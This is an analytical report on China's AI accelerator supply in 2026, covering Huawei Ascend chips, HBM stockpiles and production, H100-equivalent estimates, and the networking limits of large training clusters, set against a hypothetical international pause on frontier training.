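One bad layer or bond can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of surviving, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that even SK Hynix, the market leader, told investors that making shorter stacks is a way to produce more stacks from the same capacity.

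Patel and colleagues think restrictions on the newest bonding machines matter little, because older ones can do the same work more slowly. Equipment for making the vertical holes matters more, but in September 2025 CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could still buy it from Japan. Epoch AI lists etching machines from the American firm Lam Research as controlled and those from Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. A coalition trying to slow Chinese HBM would therefore depend heavily on Japan, as it does for photoresist.

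### From stacks to finished accelerators

The conversion from memory to accelerators is a single line:

accelerators = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

Huawei's 910B uses four 16 GB stacks of HBM, and its 910C uses eight. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM, uses four stacks of 24 or 36 GB. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 per cent for Huawei, lower than the 90 per cent used above to estimate SMIC's potential output. At 80 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 950DTs would need 100,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 500,000 stacks.

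China's largest supply of HBM so far is a stockpile from just before the American ban. The US Commerce Department announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that reached China, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million, 7 million of them in the last month before the deadline. They estimate that this is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each, which assumes no packaging losses. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, it would be enough for 1.3 million.

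Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million memory stacks left at the start of 2026, enough to make 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. Counting packaging losses, Huawei used 1.5 million of these to produce 300,000 910Bs and 6.1 million to produce 610,000 910Cs. The estimate is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70 per cent of the stockpile, only 1.5 million stacks would have remained.

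### Huawei's memory in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, divided among five sources of memory:

| Source of memory | Chip | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 910C | 280,000 |
| Stockpile saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| Slower Chinese memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |

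Huawei cannot use the old stockpile for the 950DT, because that chip needs larger and faster stacks than Samsung's HBM2E. Production of the 910C will end when the stockpile runs out.

The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. More recent reporting suggests that the trade continues but does not measure it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules. A coalition that included Korea could easily target a chip that uses Korean memory, unless Huawei had already stockpiled enough.

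Huawei's request to its customers and Beijing's position in the 2025 trade talks are also evidence that HBM is the scarcest input. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. At 0.2 defects per cm², the logic for 5 million would take about 40,000 wafers a month, two-thirds of their figure for SMIC's capacity that year.

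Reports that SMIC cannot meet demand do not necessarily contradict this. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which do not need scarce HBM, so SMIC's wafer supply could well limit production of those chips while memory limits the rest.

### Forecasts of Chinese HBM

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on data from Patel's firm, gives 2.2 million stacks and as many as 400,000 910Cs, but that many chips would need at least 3.2 million stacks. Erich Grunewald, an analyst of chip export controls, put the number of stacks at about 7 million.

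Forecasters can reach either figure from similar factories, depending on which wafers they count. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer holds about 580 memory dies of 110 mm², a plausible size. That makes 72 eight-layer stacks if nothing fails, and 18 at a yield of 25 per cent. At 18 stacks per wafer, 30,000 wafers a month would make 6.5 million stacks a year.

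But on this schedule CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI says that allowing for both effects cut its estimate of Huawei's output by three quarters. The same adjustment lowers the 6.5 million to 1.6 million. Timing alone could explain most of the gap between the forecasts, though Grunewald may also have assumed better yields or more wafers. The lower figures are the better guide to accelerators finished in 2026, while the higher ones are closer to what CXMT could make in 2027.

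Events since then suggest that even 1.6 million was too optimistic for 2026. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3 had slipped to the second half of the year. A Tom's Hardware survey published after CXMT's 30 October results found that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output from it. Some of Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory may therefore not arrive until 2027.

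### CXMT's latest memory

CXMT is nevertheless moving up a generation, to HBM3E. It has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and in late October expected to begin limited production within two months, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips meet specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise yields.

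CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. Tom's Hardware does not specify whether a unit is a stack or a wafer. The plant would make enough HBM for only 72,000 950DTs a year if a unit is a stack, but could make enough for more than a million if it is a wafer.

CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM, because each wafer it uses for HBM is one it cannot sell as ordinary memory. DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 as other memory makers moved production to HBM (Grunewald and Akula, 2026, *High-Bandwidth Memory*). CXMT earned a gross margin of almost 85 per cent on its main business in the first half of 2026. A government that wanted accelerators more than profits could still order it to switch.

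CXMT has plenty of wafers to convert, with three fabs of about 100,000 wafers a month each. Patel and colleagues argue that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of that capacity. At 18 stacks per wafer, 125,000 wafers a month would yield 27 million stacks a year, which is consistent with their claim. But in 2025 CXMT did not yet have the tools to convert its ordinary lines. A holdout would therefore be limited by the equipment and skill for drilling and stacking, and a coalition would have to cut those off early to keep the limit in place.

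### With Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI extends its model to 2028 by assuming that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a year later. It also assumes that Huawei will get 65 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2028 and all of XMC's, and that XMC will make a tenth as much as CXMT. On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when it would total just under a million H100-equivalents.

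Epoch AI also considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply it in 2028, which would raise its output to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan has since put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 GB, the same quantity would cost between $300 billion and $440 billion, and buying that much would raise the price further.

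The 1 per cent figure leaves out chips without HBM. In 2026 Huawei should make about three times as many 950PRs as 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and both contain the same compute die. Counting only the chips with HBM therefore misses most of the computing power that China could produce in its own factories.

Memory should limit Huawei less in 2028 than it does now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. Huawei could narrow the per-gigabyte gap by pairing more logic with each HBM stack, but this would use more of SMIC's wafers and could make wafer supply the limit again.

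### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei responded to the shortage by making two versions of one chip, the 950PR and the 950DT, with the same compute dies but different memory. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026), which also gives figures for the 960DT, due in early 2027.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
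| Ascend 910C | Mostly Samsung HBM2E | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Reportedly Korean HBM for the most part | Up to 288 GB | Up to 9.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

Huawei calls both of its own memories HBM but does not say who makes them. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies. That suggests something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 96 GB version of the 950DT also looks designed around what CXMT can make. It keeps the full bandwidth of 4 TB per second, so it probably has four eight-layer stacks instead of four twelve-layer ones, which are harder to make.

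Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill resembles the forward pass of pre-training because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. The 950PR also has about the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth as Nvidia's H100. It can perform about 625 8-bit operations for each byte its memory delivers, compared with about 590 for the H100, which has a bandwidth of about 3.35 TB per second. On paper, the 950PR is therefore roughly half an H100 with more memory, and slow memory alone should not stop it from doing pre-training. Its software and the links between chips could still limit its performance.

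The 950PR is much worse at the text generation that reinforcement learning relies on. It would take 31 milliseconds to read the 50 GB of weights in the earlier example, compared with 12.5 for the 950DT, so it would generate a single text at no more than 32 tokens a second instead of 80. Patel and colleagues dismiss slower memory as unsuitable for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning and for serving many users. That objection is reasonable for those uses but has little bearing on pre-training. A holdout could pre-train on 950PRs and save its 950DTs for generation. Huawei already intends to divide inference between the two chips in a similar way.

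Huawei is also designing memory that it hopes will make the compromise unnecessary. It plans to present a design with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, at a conference in February 2027. According to unwire.hk, the design bonds five whole wafers directly together instead of using vertical copper-filled holes, as standard HBM does. That would avoid one of the steps for which China still buys foreign tools. Huawei has not disclosed the manufacturer or the yield, and UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether it can make the memory economically.

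## What the Ascend chips deliver and how much computation China makes in a year

Memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish, and their total computation also depends on the speed of each one. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

The table gives 8-bit speeds in PFLOPS (10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second). The three chips marked with an asterisk cannot calculate in the 8-bit format used for training, so the table lists twice their 16-bit speed.

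| Chip | Process | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Bandwidth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B* | 7nm-class | 0.8 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2023 |
| Ascend 910C* | 7nm-class | 1.6 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | SMIC N+3 | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC N+3 | 1 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | SMIC N+3 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Early 2027 |
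| Ascend 960PR | SMIC N+3 | 2 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | Third quarter 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Probably N+4 | 3.6 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | Not announced | 7.2 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 2029 |
| Nvidia A100* | TSMC 7nm-class | 0.6 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 2020 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 5nm-class | 2 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | TSMC 5nm-class | 4.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3nm-class | 17.5 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | Late 2026 |

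Most of the Huawei figures come from the company's September 2026 roadmap, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Huawei calls its figures for the 980 preliminary. On this schedule, Huawei would match the H100 in 2027, five years after Nvidia, and pass the B300 in 2029, four years after Nvidia. No chip Huawei has announced would reach Rubin's speed.

### How number formats mislead

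Accelerators store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four, which allows only 16 different values. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and take up less memory, so a chip usually runs about twice as fast each time the length halves.

Training is more sensitive to rounding than running a finished model, because it adds up many tiny changes to the weights, and a short number format can round them away. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in a longer format and do most of the multiplication in a shorter one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8 in 2024. FP4 is common for running finished models but newer in training.

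The training-time formula counts operations regardless of how many bits they use, so the peak speed should be the one for the format in which the developer will train. Comparing chips across formats produces large errors. Huawei gives the 960PR an FP4 speed of 8 PFLOPS, which looks four times as fast as the H100's 2 PFLOPS in FP8, but both chips reach 2 PFLOPS in FP8. Headline speeds for whole clusters have the same problem. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, puts a cluster of 15,488 Huawei chips at 120 EFLOPS. That matches the 960PR's FP4 speed, but the same cluster would reach about 31 EFLOPS in FP8.

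Nvidia's data sheets can also mislead, because the FP8 speed they list for the H100, almost 4 PFLOPS, assumes that half of the model's weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary training does not meet that condition, so the table uses the lower, "dense" figure.

US export rules try to avoid this problem with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire used it to argue that Huawei's chips were getting worse. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who helped design the US chip controls as an official. By this measure the 950 is about a third weaker than the 910C, and he thought the drop could mean that SMIC was struggling to make good chips. Huawei's switch to smaller dies, probably to improve yield, would explain the drop equally well.

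For FP8 training, the order reverses, and the newer 950 outperforms the 910C despite containing 40 per cent less logic silicon. The 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS, while the 910C has no FP8 mode and does every operation in 16 bits at about 0.8 PFLOPS.

### What the roadmap's doublings rest on

Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and the 960PR by one quarter. Before that, both Epoch AI and McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If Huawei keeps to the new dates, Nvidia's best chip will be about nine times as fast in FP8. But the 960DT may depend on Korean memory, in which case a coalition could stop most of its production.

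The manufacturing process contributes little to these gains. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3, like the 950, and the 970 to move only to N+4, so most of the extra speed has to come from more silicon in each package. If the 960 has twice as much logic as the 950, it needs about 1,600 mm². Two 800 mm² dies would each be close to the largest a lithography machine can print. At 0.2 defects per cm², only 20 per cent of them would work, compared with 45 per cent of 400 mm² dies. Using four 400 mm² dies instead would yield about two and a half times as much working silicon from each wafer, but the package would be harder to assemble.

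A chip made this way does the work of two 950s but also uses as much silicon as two, so a fixed number of wafers produces about the same total computation. The 960DT also has twice the memory of the larger 950DT. Its advantage is that a cluster of a given speed needs half as many packages and fewer links between them. The 970 is a bigger improvement for a country short of HBM, because it does 80 per cent more 8-bit arithmetic than the 960DT with the same amount of memory.

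Huawei's claim that computing power doubles with each generation also depends on the number format. The 970 is 1.8 times as fast as the 960 in FP8, and its FP4 speed of 14 PFLOPS is 3.5 times that of the 960DT. Tom's Hardware infers from the 960PR's higher FP4 speed that Huawei has substantially reworked its low-precision circuits. These changes would help inference a great deal, but would help a training run only if the developer could train in FP4.

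Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, credits the gains of the Ascend 970 and 980 to the company's tau scaling law. He cannot mean stacked logic, since the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is not due until 2030.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts each type of chip into H100s by dividing its dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1.979 PFLOPS. For the 910C it divides the FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed instead. Applied to its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, the method gives:

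| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips from the same year have the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6 per cent.

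The total can overstate training capacity in two ways. It counts a 910C as 0.79 of an H100, which is fair for FP16 work, but an H100 runs twice as fast in FP8 training and a 910C does not. In FP8, a 910C is therefore equivalent to only 0.39 of an H100, and the total falls to about 710,000 H100 equivalents. The total also includes chips that a holdout could not keep making. Without the 910Cs and the 950DTs that use smuggled memory, about 990,000 chips remain, equivalent to 500,000 H100s. This better reflects a year's output after a coalition has closed the border, although it assumes that Huawei can get all the memory for its 950PRs inside China.

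McGuire measured output by total processing performance. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His high case doubles each number. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by half in each of the next two years.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's output, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
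| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents, high case | 0.6 million | 1.3 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents, median case | 0.3 million | 0.65 million | 1 million |

The often-quoted fall from 4 to 2 per cent is therefore McGuire's generous case. In his median case, the share is under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. The lower two rows apply Epoch AI's conversion to his chip counts. In them, Huawei's output triples, and its share shrinks only because Nvidia's output grows faster. That faster growth would not help a coalition whose members had stopped training larger models. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for 2026 is between McGuire's two cases.

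Output could be much larger by 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China processes two million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The scenario assumes that an Ascend 980 would reach 16 PFLOPS in FP4, or about 8 in FP8, which is close to the 7.2 that Huawei has since announced. But it assumes that memory makers can keep buying equipment for four more years, which a coalition would try to prevent.

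### The case that domestic supply is adequate

Nvidia took a very different view when it lobbied the Trump administration in 2025 for permission to sell better chips to China. In its report, which The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". It estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025. It expected SMIC to reach 50,000 910Cs a month by the end of 2026 and to make several million 910Bs in 2027.

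These forecasts are less alarming when converted into H100 equivalents. If SMIC made 50,000 910Cs a month, a year's output would equal about 470,000 H100s, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends in 2026. Three million 910Bs would equal 1.2 million H100s, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output. The report contained no modelling of Nvidia's own and did not mention the difference in performance between the two companies' chips.

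Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, pointed out to The Wire China that the report counted two to three million chips that TSMC had made for Huawei. He asked why Huawei would go to TSMC if it could make that many at home. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips for its domestic customers.

Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, more than enough for a large domestic market. However, their calculation covers only dies, and finished chips also need memory.

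At the other extreme, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's 2025 output is four times as high. Part of the difference may come from chips made with foreign dies and memory, and those chips are weak evidence of what China can make alone.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, because Nvidia wanted to sell the H200 in China and McGuire was defending controls he had helped to write. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argued that a policy of allowing exports only of chips slightly better than China's best gives companies a reason to exaggerate how good the Chinese chips are. The estimates still agree fairly well on the number of chips. The dispute is mostly over what would count as enough. A supply far too small for the world market, or even for China's own,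 could be enough for one training run.

### What China already owns

A holdout would start with the accelerators already in its data centres and add whatever its factories could make. Patel and colleagues' shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 and the same conversion rates give a rough inventory for the end of 2026.

| Holding | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
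| Ascends shipped in 2024 | 507,000 | 200,000 |
| Ascends shipped in 2025 | 805,000 | 575,000 |
| Ascends made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese accelerators, 2025–26 | Unknown | About 360,000 |
| Nvidia chips sold under licence in 2026 | About 80,000 | About 80,000 |
| Older and smuggled Nvidia chips | Unknown | Unknown |

The rows with numbers add up to about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Some of the 2026 chips will not be in service until 2027. Huawei's account supports part of the total. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have installed over 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs. Each holds up to 384 chips, so 1,000 full supernodes would hold 384,000, more than half of the 910Cs Huawei shipped in 2025.

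The figure for other Chinese makers rests on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing power. Cambricon, one of Huawei's larger rivals, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. McGuire puts the performance of Cambricon's best chip, the Siyuan 590, at 80 per cent of an A100's, so 300,000 of them would match only about 76,000 H100s. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own chips, and compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory.

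The Nvidia row is based on $2.4 billion of licensed sales at an assumed $30,000 a chip. If Nvidia had sold China three million H200s in 2026, a scenario McGuire considered, those sales would have added more computing power than everything else in the table combined. Beijing kept Nvidia's licensed chips out for a long time, according to The Wire China, and Nvidia has now stopped shipping them. A coalition's largest possible loss in a single year might therefore come from sales made just before a pause.

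Older Nvidia chips add less computing power than one might expect from their number. The H20, a weakened version of the H200 that Nvidia made for China, has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. Even a million H20s would match fewer than 170,000 H100s. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely because smuggling leaves few records. These chips may matter more for training than the table indicates, since Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The inventory should not include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because a coalition could cut it off.

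### Why the chips do not add up to one cluster

Nobody could train one model on all 2.1 million H100-equivalents together. In the usual method of training, the chips divide each step of the work, exchange their results and then start the next step together, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones. If a developer combined 50,000 Ascend 950s, at 1 PFLOPS each, with 50,000 910Bs, at 0.39 PFLOPS each in FP16, and gave every chip an equal share of the work, the 950s would slow to the pace of the 910Bs. The whole cluster would reach 39,000 PFLOPS, less than the 50,000 the 950s would reach alone.

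Engineers can give slower chips less work. In the example, a perfect split would raise the total to about 70,000 PFLOPS. But the split must also fit each chip's memory, and the software must keep the work balanced for weeks. The two chips use different number formats, so the developer has to run everything in FP16 or manage two kinds of rounding error in one model.

Software also makes it harder to combine chips from different brands. Programs for Nvidia's chips rely on its CUDA programming system, while Huawei's chips use CANN, so a developer would have to write and tune the demanding parts twice and check that both versions gave matching results. Combining two generations of Ascend can cause similar trouble. Epoch AI notes that the 950 adds a way of running programs that resembles Nvidia's, and code that uses it will not run on a 910C.

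Nvidia's fast links connect only Nvidia GPUs, and Huawei's UnifiedBus connects only equipment designed for it, so traffic between Nvidia and Huawei chips would have to use an ordinary data-centre network. In Nvidia's Blackwell systems, each chip has about a ninth as much bandwidth on that network as it has inside its rack.

A developer with mixed hardware would do better to pre-train on one large group of identical chips and use the rest for experiments and reinforcement learning. The 950PR and 950DT are the most plausible chips to combine in a single run because they share a compute die and software.

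### One developer's share

DeepSeek's plans give some idea of what a leading company can obtain without special treatment. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. They would provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, or 9 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026, and would take up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. DeepSeek plans to use them mainly to run its models, so the number available for a training run could be much smaller.

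If Beijing made frontier training a national priority, it could go further by concentrating chips in one developer. McGuire doubts that Huawei can meet China's demand, but he told ChinaTalk that concentrating the country's chips might support one serious competitor in the Chinese market. Assigning half of the 1.07 million Ascend 950s made in 2026 to one developer would give it about 535,000 compatible chips. Other companies would still have the remaining 950s and all the older chips for their own users.

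A reasonable estimate is therefore a tenth of a year's output for a company acting alone, and about a third for one with state backing. On paper, that third equals about 270,000 H100s, almost the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire described in December 2025 as the largest AI data centre then operating.

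## Connecting many weak chips into one training machine

A Chinese developer with state backing might get a third of a year's Ascend output, nominally equivalent to about 270,000 H100s. In practice a training run would get less out of them, because the chips must exchange data throughout the run and more chips are needed when each one is weaker.

### Why four slow chips do not equal one fast chip

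Suppose one layer of a model needs 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP to process a batch of text. A chip running at 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second finishes in 5 milliseconds. Four chips running at 10<sup>15</sup> each also finish the arithmetic in 5 milliseconds, but each has only a partial result, and they must add these together before the next layer can start.

Suppose n chips add their results together twice per layer, and each sum takes up 0.25 GB. In the usual method, each chip sends 2 × (n − 1) ÷ n times the size of the sum, or (n − 1) ÷ n GB for both sums. Over a link that carries 400 GB per second, this takes 2.5 × (n − 1) ÷ n milliseconds.

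| Slow chips | Arithmetic (ms) | Communication (ms) | Total (ms) | Speed-up over one slow chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

The four slow chips take 38 per cent longer than the fast chip, and seven are needed to match it. Each added chip helps less, because communication alone takes almost 2.5 milliseconds. Over an ordinary data-centre link of 50 GB per second, communication would take eight times as long, and the layer would need 20 milliseconds however many chips shared it.

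These numbers are roughly right for one layer of Pangu Ultra MoE, a large Huawei model, processing 16,000 tokens. Real systems can do better than the table shows by giving chips other work while data are in transit, though this takes extra memory and careful scheduling.

### Four ways to divide the work

A large model has to be split across chips because it does not fit on one. *AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, reports that common training settings take up 18 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight takes two bytes. Its gradient (the correction that the backward pass computes), a high-precision copy of the weight and two running statistics take four bytes each. At that rate, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 50 TB, slightly more than the memory of 384 Ascend 910Cs.

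Developers divide the work in four main ways and usually combine them.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model, with its own share of the text | Gradients for all the weights | Once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results for every token | Several times per layer |
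| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Results for every token to the next group, gradients back to the previous one | Whenever a batch moves between groups |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens to the chips that hold their experts, and the results back | Twice per layer with experts |

Data parallelism tolerates slow links best because the groups of chips communicate so rarely, but each group needs enough memory for the whole model. A variant called ZeRO saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip, which gathers the rest of a layer's weights just before using them. Bai and colleagues point out that this traffic, unlike the traffic in tensor parallelism, does not grow with the amount of text on each chip. They keep the groups small because ZeRO slows down badly when too many chips join one exchange.

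Pipeline parallelism sends data only between neighbouring groups, but it leaves chips idle. The last group cannot start until the first batch has passed through all the others. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's Pangu team (2025) measured this idle time at 19 per cent with a standard pipeline of 16 groups. Giving each group two separate sections of the model cut it to 10.5 per cent.

Tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest links, so developers often keep each group of chips inside one server. Pangu Ultra MoE instead spreads the 256 experts in each layer over 32 chips in several servers, and each token uses eight experts. Broadcasting every token to all 32 chips would mean sending it 32 times, while sending it only to the experts it needs takes eight transfers, many of them between servers. Huawei's two-step method makes three transfers between servers and does the remaining sorting inside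 each server, where the links are faster.

### Huawei's supernodes

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting far more of them with fast links. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 CPUs in 16 racks. Each server holds eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Four of the racks contain only additional switches, which connect every server to every other through a network called Unified Bus.

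Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, report that in this design bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within one, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer. A developer can therefore spread tensor and expert parallelism over hundreds of chips instead of eight. Traffic between supernodes still uses a slower network, which suits data parallelism.

Nvidia's equivalent is a rack of 72 GPUs connected by NVLink. Huawei's next supernode is the Atlas 950, which it announced in September 2025 and planned to deliver at the end of 2026.

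| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 (planned) | Nvidia GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 Ascend 910C | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | 72 B300 |
| Racks | 16 | 160 | 1 |
| Peak speed for training (PFLOPS) | 290 (16-bit) | 8,200 (8-bit) | 324 (8-bit) |
| Memory | 49 TB | Up to 1,180 TB | 21 TB |
| Link speed per chip, each way | About 400 GB/s | About 1,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

In 16-bit arithmetic, a CloudMatrix 384 is about 80 per cent faster than the Nvidia rack, but it needs five times as many chips and, by Cunningham's figures, draws about 550 kilowatts. In 8-bit training the Nvidia rack is slightly faster, because the 910C gains no speed from the shorter format. Blablová and Rahman (2025) note in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that each 910C also has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth. Going by its specifications, the 950DT should close the bandwidth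 gap.

This size makes Huawei's system less reliable. Nvidia can use copper cables because its 72 chips sit in one rack. Copper cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so Huawei uses optical fibre, which needs a transceiver with a laser or light detector at each end. These parts wear out, and heat and dust degrade them.

In the layout Zuo and colleagues describe, a supernode has 48 servers, each with 112 links to the outer switches, or 5,376 links in all. If each link failed once in 100 years on average, a supernode would have a link failure about every week, and a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 260 supernodes, would have one every 38 minutes. A single failure removes less than 1 per cent of a server's outside bandwidth, so the run can continue if the network can route around it. Without rerouting, optical link failures would interrupt the run almost as often as chip failures.

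### How much of the peak speed a training run gets

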